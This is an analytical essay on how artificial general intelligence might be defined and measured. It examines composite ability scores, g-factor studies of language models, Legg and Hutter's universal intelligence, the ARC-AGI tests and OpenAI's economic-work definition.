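The questions in the paper are only examples. Hendrycks and colleagues describe each task and let graders use the best tests available at the time, which makes it harder for a company to raise its score by training on a fixed set of questions. But it also means two graders may reach different totals. Even a single team can make scoring errors. The first version of the paper mistakenly gave GPT-5 a total of 58 because the summary table listed 5 for working memory, while the detailed table listed 4.

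It is also unclear how far a score of 57 is below what a real person would get. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100 represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, not simply someone with a college degree. Many graduates would presumably lose points on calculus or musical judgement. Burnell and colleagues complain that existing benchmarks, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance.

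These scores date from October 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues' project website lists AGI scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, not for any 2026 models. The 2026 models are clearly stronger. On a different single-number index from the research group Epoch AI, GPT-5 scored 150.0 on its release in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. But scores on one scale can't be converted to the other, and a rise on Epoch's index could come entirely from abilities on which GPT-5 already scored well.

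### Averaging over a zero

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power. But their total score is a plain sum, so strong abilities can make up for a missing one. They acknowledge that a system could score 90 with zero for memory storage, and would then have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed changing the formula instead. Fourati's starting point is the generalised mean, a family of averages with an adjustable exponent $p$. For ten scores $s_1$ to $s_{10}$ it is

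$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^p + s_2^p + \dots + s_{10}^p}{10}\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary arithmetic mean. As $p$ falls, low scores pull the result down more. At $p = 0$, where the formula is undefined, $M_p$ is taken to be the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. At $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. To avoid committing to one exponent, Fourati averaged $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1.

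On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-5's ten scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their arithmetic mean is 57. Their geometric mean is 0, because a single zero makes the product zero, whatever the other scores are. To avoid this, Fourati replaced zeros with a floor of 0.000001 on a scale of 0 to 1, or 0.0001 on a scale of 0 to 100. The results below use the published total of 57 and show what happens if the floor is 1 instead of 0.0001.

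| Way of combining GPT-5's scores | Floor of 0.0001 | Floor of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57 | 57 |
| Geometric mean | 15 | 39 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 9 |
| Fourati's average over all exponents | 23 | 36 |

Fourati's own figures for GPT-5 are slightly higher because they use the uncorrected working memory score. They are 58 for the arithmetic mean, 16 for the geometric mean and 24 for the new measure. GPT-4, which has four zeros, gets 7 on the new measure.

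The floor that replaces a score of zero affects the geometric mean far too much. GPT-5's mean is about 10 with a floor of 0.000001 on the 0-to-100 scale, and 39 with a floor of 1. Fourati describes the floor as too small to affect the scores, but that is true only of the nine that aren't zero. No psychologist could say whether a model that fails every memory question should score 0.000001 or 1 for memory. Averaging over exponents reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

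A low floor can also produce strange rankings. A system that scores 100 on nine abilities and 0 on memory storage has an arithmetic mean of 90 but a geometric mean, with Fourati's floor, of 25. If GPT-5 scored 1 out of 100 on memory storage and its other scores stayed the same, its geometric mean would be 39. It would then outrank the first system, which equals or beats it on the other nine abilities, most of them by a wide margin. Fourati discusses a similar case, a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 on memory storage, and takes the large jump in its overall score as a sign that fixing one bottleneck improves the whole system. Fixing a bottleneck might do that, but the formula would give the same jump even if the system had become no more useful.

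Fourati argues that scoring should penalize imbalance because abilities depend on each other. In people, reasoning draws on working memory, and learning needs durable long-term memory. That is a good reason to distrust a high average, but a machine's abilities may not depend on each other in the same way. GPT-5 has full marks for mathematics despite scoring 40 for working memory and zero for memory storage, so its poor memory did not stop it from solving the mathematics problems in this battery. Poor memory would probably hold the model back on a job that takes weeks, but the mathematics tests include nothing like that.

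Fourati's external check is weak. It compares the scores of only two models with their results on two different benchmarks. GPT-5's score of 24 is closer than 58 to the 10% and 18% that versions of the model scored on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-4's score of 7 is close to its 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. But there is no reason to expect the percentage of puzzles a model solves to match its percentage of the way to AGI, and one could match any low score by choosing a hard enough test.

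The choice to weight abilities equally also affects the total. GPT-5 gets 29 of its 57 points from general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, the three abilities that are closest to school subjects and that benefit most from training on huge amounts of text. If we merged them into one ability and weighted the resulting eight equally, GPT-5 would score 47. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weightings could be reasonable. Printing the lowest score next to the mean, as in "57, with a low of 0", is a simple way to guard against misreading without the need for a floor, because readers can see at once that something is missing.

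### Profiles instead of a total

The third attempt, DeepMind's cognitive framework of March 2026, gives no total score. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning and holding back impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on several of the basic ones. The researchers expect a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten to fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

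The protocol has three stages. Evaluators first give the system a broad set of tests for each faculty, and an independent party checks both the tests and the results. The tests should include some that are easy for people but may be hard for machines. A large sample of people then takes the same tests, with the same instructions, answer format and access to tools. Finally, the evaluators calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty and plot the ten percentages as a profile.

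Burnell and colleagues propose comparing systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. This is a lower bar than the skilled adults of the 2023 levels, but it is more practical because the same sample can be used for every test. They think a system above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. They chose the 99th percentile, rather than requiring a system to beat the best person on each faculty, because the error margin on a maximum is hard to estimate. They also caution that even a representative sample will miss some of what humans can do, so a perfect profile would need more scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions from it.

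Both this list and Hendrycks's have ten entries, but the entries differ. Burnell and colleagues count attention, learning and metacognition as separate faculties, but not mathematics. They leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, and recommend measuring it separately. Leaving out speed would raise GPT-5's average on the Hendrycks scale from 57 to 60.

The two groups also disagree about tools. Developers can make up for a model's missing long-term memory by giving it a very long text to read each time, or by letting it search a store of documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these fixes "capability contortions" and argue that they mask the weakness, which will show in work that builds up over days or weeks. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, because that is what people use and because developers often don't disclose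 how the parts fit together. They concede that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. If an assistant writes notes to a file and consults them the next day, Burnell's group would give it credit for memory, while by Hendrycks's reasoning it is only working around its lack of memory. Burnell's approach is more useful to an employer, provided the tests run long enough to expose notes that don't work.

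A profile still involves averaging within each ability. Memory, for example, covers many separate tasks, and someone has to combine the results into a single position for each person and each system. Burnell and colleagues mention simple aggregation and item-response theory, a statistical method that accounts for each question's difficulty, but don't choose between them. A system that remembers text perfectly but can't remember faces could get a middling memory score that doesn't accurately describe its memory for either.

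So far the framework is mostly a plan. The paper profiles three hypothetical systems, and good tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition are scarce. Burnell and colleagues launched a contest alongside the paper on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these four faculties and of executive functions. Results were due on 1 June 2026.

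### Is there a g factor in language models?

An average works better for people than for GPT-5 because the correlations between people's scores on different cognitive tests are nearly all positive. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of test tend to do better than average on the others, even when the tests seem unrelated. To explain this, he proposed a single underlying variable, which he called g, for general intelligence.

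To measure g, psychologists give many people many tests and look for the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. This sum is the first principal component, and the share of the differences that it captures shows how strong g is. If $K$ tests all correlate with one another at the same value $r$, the share is

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

When four tests all correlate with one another at 0.9, a single component explains 92.5% of the variance in their standardized scores. The share falls to 55% when the correlations are 0.4. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the share for people is typically 40–60%.

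Krakauer distinguishes two meanings of g. Psychometric g is the statistical pattern, which is very well established. Different test batteries yield almost the same g, and it helps predict school results and job performance. Psychological g is a single mental capacity that causes the pattern, and psychologists dispute whether it exists. The pattern could also arise because every test draws on an overlapping mix of many small processes, or because abilities help one another develop.

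Neither sense of "general intelligence" matches its meaning in "artificial general intelligence". The statistic describes differences within a population, so it can't be calculated from a single model or person. A population could have a very strong g without having any competent members. If three models scored 10, 20 and 30 on every test, the first component would account for 100% of the differences between them, though all three would be bad at everything. Finding g in models would therefore show that one number summarizes their differences fairly well, which anyone who publishes a single score has to assume, but it wouldn't show that AGI is near.

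The largest study, by Ilić and Gignac in 2024, analysed 591 language models on 12 benchmarks. As Krakauer reports, they found a dominant general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance, somewhat more than is usual in people. They preferred to call this factor "achievement" rather than intelligence. The benchmarks mostly tested what psychologists call crystallised ability (knowledge and skills already learned), and Ilić and Gignac found little evidence of fluid ability (solving unfamiliar problems).

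Krakauer asked how the pattern changed over time, using 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and 14 benchmarks. Only 42% of the possible scores were available, since developers rarely run old benchmarks on new models. For the 19 models with full results on five benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance. Krakauer then split the models by release date and used four benchmarks: one of general knowledge, two of mathematics and one of coding.

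| Release period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer reads the fall from 92% to 64% as a sign of specialisation. In 2023 developers mostly made models bigger, and the models improved at everything together. From late 2024 developers trained some models to reason at length before answering. This helped more with hard mathematics than with recalling facts, and a second factor seemed to appear.

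That may be right, but the last row rests on four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm a second factor. With four models and four tests, the first component would explain around 60% of the variance by chance even if the scores were unrelated, so 64% is hardly evidence of a pattern. The 92% is stronger evidence, since eight models with unrelated scores would give roughly 50%.

Saturation could also have caused the fall. By 2025 the best models were scoring above 90% on several of these benchmarks. When nearly all models answer almost every question correctly, the remaining differences between their scores are largely noise, which doesn't correlate from one test to another. A class of excellent students taking easy exams would show the same drop even if none of them had specialised.

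The high figures have a similar problem in the other direction. Psychologists try to sample people from a population, but companies design each model to beat the last one. Later models therefore do better than early ones on everything, which pushes correlations up even if no shared ability lies behind them. The models also learn from overlapping text, and developers tune them for the benchmarks they expect to face. Comparing a few dozen models released within the same few months, on tests where none comes close to a perfect score, would avoid the effects of both time and saturation.

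## Can intelligence be defined without reference to humans?

Morris, Hendrycks, Burnell and their colleagues all scored machines against people or a list of human abilities. Universal intelligence, the formula Legg and Hutter published in 2007, uses neither. It scores any agent, whether a person, a dog or a chess program, on how well it does across every environment a computer could simulate.

### Universal intelligence, step by step

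Legg and Hutter begin with an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins each round and the agent guesses how many will land heads, earning 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the coins are fair, an agent that always guesses one head is right half the time. If they are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess. The agent doesn't have to be told the goal because it can work it out from the rewards, much as a dog learns a trick from treats.

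Legg and Hutter define an agent's success in an environment as the total reward it can expect to collect there, written $V_\mu^\pi$ for an agent $\pi$ and an environment $\mu$. They consider only environments whose rewards never total more than 1, so $V_\mu^\pi$ is always finite.

Legg and Hutter take the "wide range of environments" to be every environment that a computer program can generate, including those that involve chance. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Someone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces those four numbers for $k = 1$ to $4$ and then gives 58.

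To measure simplicity, they use Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. The record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record itself will reproduce it. If $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of an environment, its weight is $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. Universal intelligence, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is the weighted sum of the agent's expected rewards:

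$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

A toy case with three environments shows how the sum works. Game 1 rewards pressing the left button. Game 2 mostly rewards alternating between left and right. Game 3 rewards only agents that pass up small gains now for larger ones later. Agent A always presses left. Agent B learns by trying things out, so it misses some reward in the easiest game.

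| Game | Complexity | Weight | A's expected reward | B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 bits | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 4 bits | 0.0625 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 7 bits | 0.0078 | 0 | 0.9 |
| **Weighted sum** | | | **0.263** | **0.213** |

A learns nothing and B does well in all three games, but A still wins because Game 1 has more than three times the weight of the other two combined.

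The full sum covers infinitely many environments, and inflexible agents generally do badly across them. Deep Blue would score very low, because chess takes a fairly long program to describe and Deep Blue does nothing useful elsewhere. Legg and Hutter argue that it would score lower than a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. AIXI, a hypothetical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment consistent with its observations so far, weights them by simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter didn't know where people would fall on this scale. They thought some learning algorithms might outscore us, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

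### The choice of reference machine

Complexity depends on the computer. A program that takes one line in one programming language may take ten in another. Suppose a different reference machine has a 2-bit program for the alternating game and a 4-bit program for the left-button game, which swaps the first two complexities in the table. B now wins by 0.270 to 0.113, even though both agents behave as before and collect the same rewards.

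Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way. They pointed to a theorem that limits how much complexity can differ between two universal computers. Either computer can run the other's programs if it first loads a translator, so switching computers adds at most the translator's length to any complexity. A few hundred bits hardly matter when judging whether a trillion-digit string is simple, but they matter a great deal in a weighted sum where each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. The swap changed two complexities by two bits each, which multiplied one weight by four and divided the other by four.

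In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show how bad the problem can get. They describe an environment in which one particular first action earns the agent the maximum reward forever and any other earns it nothing. They give this environment 99.9% of the total weight and divide the remaining 0.1% among all the others. This still counts as a universal weighting, because every computable environment has some weight. But every agent now scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on one arbitrary action.

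AIXI can score close to zero with weights like these. Leike and Hutter can also bring any computable agent close to the maximum score, even one that does nothing, by punishing every departure from the way that agent behaves. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a theory of intelligence only relative to a reference machine.

An intelligence measure could require a simple, natural reference machine, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". Legg and Hutter expected that changing from one simple machine to another would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agree that their rigged machines are unnatural. One researcher tried ranking universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, and proved that the method gives no stable answer. Another option is to require a short translator to and from a standard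 machine, but someone must still choose the standard. This requirement may also exclude few rigged machines, because one rigged by a factor of about a thousand needs only about ten extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs.

Other researchers have looked for conditions that a fair machine must meet. *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) showed that the measure is biased without some such constraint. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) proposed one. It allows negative rewards and requires every environment to be exactly as complex as its mirror image, in which rewards and punishments trade places. Under this rule, an agent that ignores its rewards scores zero, because whatever it gains in one environment it loses in the mirror image. This solves the problem of the agent that does nothing. But it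 doesn't determine whether a left-button game should be simpler than an alternating one, so it leaves the disagreement between A and B unresolved.

### Tests that a computer can run

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly, even after choosing a machine. To be sure that a program is the shortest one for an environment, we would have to rule out every shorter program, and no general method can tell which of those will eventually produce something and which will run forever. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities that any program could exploit. No computer can check for every regularity, but statisticians can test for many.

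Legg and Veness (2011) built such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They generated random programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and treated each program as an environment. Random sampling produces short programs more often than long ones, so it supplies the weighting automatically. They threw out programs that ran too long, let each agent interact with the rest and averaged its rewards. The first bit of each program decided whether to reverse the rewards, so an agent acting at random scored zero.

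Legg and Veness tested most agents on 10,000 sampled programs. In the longest trials, of 100,000 rounds each, the agents ranked as theory predicted, with the random agent last, the learning algorithms above it in order of sophistication, and a practical approximation of AIXI first. In shorter trials the AIXI approximation lost its lead because it was slow to learn. Small changes to BF, such as a larger set of symbols, did not alter the ranking. Legg and Veness were encouraged that BF was the first machine they had tried, but they accepted that it was only one data point.

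They also argued that a very powerful agent would do well whichever machine is used, if it could first practise on sample environments and learn the machine's biases. This is a good defence of the test as a measure of adaptability, but it applies to agents like AIXI, which are much more powerful than any agent that anyone can build.

In a related test, the C-test, test-takers give the next letter in sequences such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m). Each question's complexity is calculated using a version of Kolmogorov complexity that also counts running time, which makes the measure computable. People have taken the C-test, with plausible results. In another experiment that Legg and Veness describe, people interacted with small, randomly generated environments and did no better than a simple learning algorithm. Legg and Veness suspected that the random patterns suited algorithms better than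 humans.

Someone who wants to use a machine may care little about its average performance across such environments. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which would start with no knowledge of Earth. A self-driving system built for our roads would drive far better on them than AIXI, but would do far worse in most other environments. Legg and Veness considered using a reference machine that resembles the real world, with three-dimensional space and elementary physics. This would make the scores more useful, but they would measure how well an agent suits our world. Someone would also have to decide which features of that world to include.

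### Skill against the efficiency of learning it

Universal intelligence depends only on how an agent behaves. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table prepared in advance. Legg and Hutter respond that a machine with a high score can solve a huge range of problems, and they don't care whether it uses a clever algorithm or such a table.

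François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed a definition in 2019 that would treat the table very differently. He defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", meaning how efficiently a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skills. Developers can give a system almost any skill by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data, so the skill alone reveals little about the system's ability to learn. In simplified form, the score for a task is

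$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

Generalisation difficulty is high when a system must use a skill in situations very different from those in which it learned the skill. If two programs play the same card game equally well, but one needs twice as much built-in knowledge and practice in total, that one gets half the score. Block's table has vast prior knowledge and learns nothing, so it scores very low however good its replies are.

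This definition doesn't mention humans either. But to compare a system with anything else, a tester has to choose a range of tasks and know how much each test-taker already knew. Chollet wanted to compare machines with people, so he designed tests that assume only "core knowledge", the basic concepts that psychologists think people are born with or acquire very early. These include the ideas that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and that quantities and shapes have certain properties. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the proposal, notes that the test assumes human core knowledge and covers only part of it.

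The choice is reasonable for comparing machines with people, but it reintroduces a reference to humans. An intelligent creature that evolved in a dark ocean and navigated by smell might have no innate idea of a coloured square, so it would have to learn what human test-takers already know. The formula could credit it for this extra learning, but a percentage of puzzles solved would not. ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation that runs the tests, defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans.

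### ARC-AGI-1, 2 and 3

Chollet published the first test in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill in every closed shape. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format but harder rules. ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover both the rules and the goal.

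| Test | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64% average on the public evaluation puzzles | o3 preview: 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing (December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 60% average | o3: 3% (April 2025); contest winner: 24% (2025) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Finished 42% of their attempts at the public games | Opus 4.6: 0.50% (at launch); GPT-5.5: 0.43%; Opus 4.7: 0.18%; GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) |

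AI systems stayed below the human average on the first test for about five years, until OpenAI's o3 exceeded it. On the second test, their scores fell back to near zero. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* compares that score with the 60% average for ordinary people, and notes that each puzzle had been solved by at least two people within two attempts. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that 1,455 teams entered that year's contest. Many of the systems worked on one puzzle at a time, writing a candidate program, checking it and revising it. The winning entry scored 24% at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. The contest strictly limited computing power, and commercial models without that limit had passed 50% by the end of the year.

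Chollet's definition centers on efficiency, which the percentage of puzzles solved doesn't measure. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. ARC-AGI-3 therefore counts actions. A system scores 100% if it completes every level using no more actions than the median person who completed that level.

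ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the foundation obtained those medians from 458 members of the public at a testing centre in San Francisco. Participants saw each game once and had one attempt. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people beat each game, not that a typical person can beat them all. All ten people who played one of the 25 public games finished it, while only two of fourteen finished another. The published results add up to 145 successes in 342 attempts, which is the 42% in the table.

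The 42% is not on the same scale as the machine scores, which also depend on the number of actions and give credit for completing some of a game's levels. The human medians are also a tougher standard than they sound, because they include only people who completed the level. At launch the standard was tougher still, since ARC Prize compared systems with the second-best person on each level. It switched to the median partly because a lucky early choice could give one player an unbeatably low action count. The whole revision, which also let very efficient play on some levels make up for weaker play on others, raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

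Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reports that every leading AI system scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 launched. Scores were no better in the spring, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Part of the problem was the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* examines why the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly on the test although it had beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed and won a randomised challenge in a game released after its training data ended.

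OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, took the ARC-AGI-3 test in September 2026 with two kinds of harness. It scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. With the other, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, it scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives scores for six reasoning settings. These range from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness, but all are at least 96.7% with the other. Memory between moves evidently mattered more than the amount of reasoning.

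ARC Prize prefers the standard harness for comparing models because every company gets the same minimal software. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. But the 99.9% score seems at least as fair for comparing a model with a person, because human players don't lose their train of thought after every move and have to reconstruct it from notes.

With its reasoning preserved and its effort set to the maximum, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines learned to finish the games. It now reports that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they learn how a game works.

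ARC Prize said at launch that a near-perfect score would not be proof of AGI, and it still doesn't call Astra AGI because the games are small and closed. Each game has a fixed goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Much of the real world isn't like that. A person starting a business has to decide what to aim for, and a sales pitch that works one day can fail the next. ARC Prize is considering future tests of open-ended innovation and of systems that improve themselves.

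Chollet's own formula gives another reason for caution, because it counts a system's prior knowledge as well as its experience inside a game, and the number of actions measures only the experience. A model trained on a large share of the world's text may already have learned a great deal about puzzles and games. Building the games from core knowledge is meant to make such learning less useful, but the score doesn't show how much of it Astra used. Astra's result is therefore strong evidence that a machine can learn an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people, but weaker evidence that it is the more efficient learner when all its earlier training is counted.

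### Intelligence as coping with scarcity

The action count also leaves out computing costs. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, while ARC Prize paid its human participants roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Pei Wang, an AGI researcher, made limited resources central to intelligence in 1995, when he defined it as the ability of an information-processing agent to adapt to its environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources". On this view, a system that already has the answer, or has unlimited time to search for it, doesn't need intelligence. An emergency room doctor needs a lot of intelligence when they must act before the test results arrive.

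Wang's definition doesn't refer to humans and applies to anything with a finite memory and a deadline. It excludes AIXI, the most intelligent agent possible by Legg and Hutter's measure, because AIXI would need unlimited computing power. Legg and Hutter replied that resource limits in a definition are "either superfluous, or wrong". If every real system has limits, there is no need to mention them. If someone invented a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent just because they had plenty of resources. They added that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

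The rat example is a good argument against scoring intelligence per unit of brain. It is a weaker argument against Wang's definition, which requires an agent to adapt under scarcity but doesn't rate it as more intelligent for having a smaller brain. The practical weakness of Wang's definition is that it has no scale or pass mark, so we can't use it to determine whether Astra is more intelligent than a rat.

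### Are humans general?

Scarcity also raises doubts about the word "general", because no agent with limited time and memory, including a person, can be good at everything. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that human intelligence is specialised for the tasks that mattered to our survival, and that we overlook this because we rarely notice the tasks we can't do. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, who would lose to an ordinary chess program. They conclude that he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it. One of the paper's four authors is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a prominent critic of the idea of AGI.

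They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, no method beats any other when results are averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. Suppose a program sees three binary digits and has to predict the fourth. Each of the eight possible openings can be followed by 0 or 1, so any rule the program follows will be right for exactly 8 of the 16 possible sequences. The program can do better only if some sequences are more likely than others and its rule happens to favour them.

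Goldfeder and colleagues infer that a system with finite energy can't be good at every computable task, and they reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible. Legg and Hutter had already answered that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because they give simple environments more weight than complex ones. They are right, but their answer depends on the reference machine, because an agent can do better than average only if some environments count for more, and the machine determines which ones do. The charge of infeasibility also seems too strong. Legg and Hutter offer a scale, and a scale can be useful even if nothing reaches the top, just as a thermometer is useful although nobody can cool anything to absolute zero.

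In 2025, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk made a different objection to LeCun's view, that it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They hold that a human brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough of any of these, so we can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems. Both claims can be true, since only the first is about a brain with unlimited resources.

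Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI). An SAI can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns new tasks, which avoids testing it on an endless list of existing ones. They expect specialised systems to outperform generalists, because a system that spreads its capacity over unrelated tasks has less for each.

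One can accept that humans are specialised and still keep the word "general". A general hospital doesn't treat horses, but we call it general because it treats most of what its patients are likely to have. Similarly, a system could count as generally intelligent if it handled the tasks that matter to us, even though these are a tiny share of all computable tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they are quibbling over a word. They answer that the word affects what researchers aim for, and that people who think humans are general tend to make imitating humans the goal.

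That is a fair warning about goals, but SAI relies on the same restriction. It has to exceed humans at "important" things, and Goldfeder and colleagues don't say who decides what those are. A shipping company and an astronomy department would write very different lists, and a system that learned everything on one list might fail on the other.

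## What happens when AGI is defined by economic work or written into a contract?

One way to choose the important tasks is to count the work that people pay for. OpenAI's 2018 Charter does this by defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This wording also mattered financially for several years, because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft treated AGI differently from everything OpenAI built before it.

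### The Charter definition, phrase by phrase

"Highly autonomous" rules out a system that needs a person to steer it through every step, but it is unclear how much help is too much. Even a paralegal has a boss who explains assignments and checks the results. The plural "systems" leaves open whether AGI has to be a single machine. A thousand specialised programs, such as one for tax returns and another for X-rays, could together outperform people at most work even if none of them was general.

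"Outperform" could refer to quality, speed or cost, and a system can beat humans on one of these but not another. In *GDPval*, an OpenAI test of professional work, GPT-5 worked about 90 times faster than human experts but had a win rate of 39% against them (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). "Humans" could mean typical workers or the best ones.

"Most" is the hardest word to define, because it could refer to tasks, jobs or wages. Suppose an economy has 100 workers in three occupations.

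| Occupation | Workers | Pay per worker | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner | 60 | $30,000 | $1.8 million |
| Clerk | 30 | $50,000 | $1.5 million |
| Lawyer | 10 | $300,000 | $3.0 million |

A system that outperforms the clerks and lawyers covers 71% of wages but only 40% of jobs, while a cleaning robot covers 60% of jobs but only 29% of wages. Counting tasks could give a third answer. A system that did four-fifths of the tasks in every occupation would be doing most of the work, but it might not be able to hold any of the jobs if the remaining fifth were essential.

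The example also shows why it matters whether physical work counts. If it doesn't, the clerk-and-lawyer system outperforms humans at all the work that counts. The Charter's wording has no exception for physical work, but GDPval leaves it out.

Nils Nilsson, an early AI researcher, had already proposed a work-based standard in a 2005 article in *AI Magazine*. His "employment test" would replace Turing's conversation with the jobs people do for pay, and he suggested measuring progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. His lecture slides list housekeeping cleaner alongside financial examiner and computer programmer, so he clearly meant to include physical work. He also wanted researchers to build general-purpose systems that people could teach, rather than a special program for each job. His test covers a wider range of work than the Charter's but sets a lower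 standard, since a machine only has to do a job acceptably rather than better than the people who do it now.

### Which year's economy?

In 1800 most American workers farmed. Machines now do much of that work far faster than people could, so by the standards of 1800 they may already outperform humans at most economically valuable work, yet people don't consider farm machines AGI. Workers moved into other jobs, and farming shrank to a small share of the economy.

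AI could have the same effect. Once a machine can do a job for pennies, that job adds little to wages or to gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces. If we keep updating the list of valuable work, it will increasingly consist of what machines can't do. A very capable system might then never outperform humans at most of the work on it.

Fixing the list on a set date would solve this, much as a price index can track a fixed basket of goods. But a system could then master every job on the list and be useless at new ones. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI that could automate all current remote work, without being fitted to the test, would probably have the general skills to learn new jobs too. That seems plausible for a single flexible system, but not for the thousand specialised programs. The question is already practical,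 since OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting as AI use grew.

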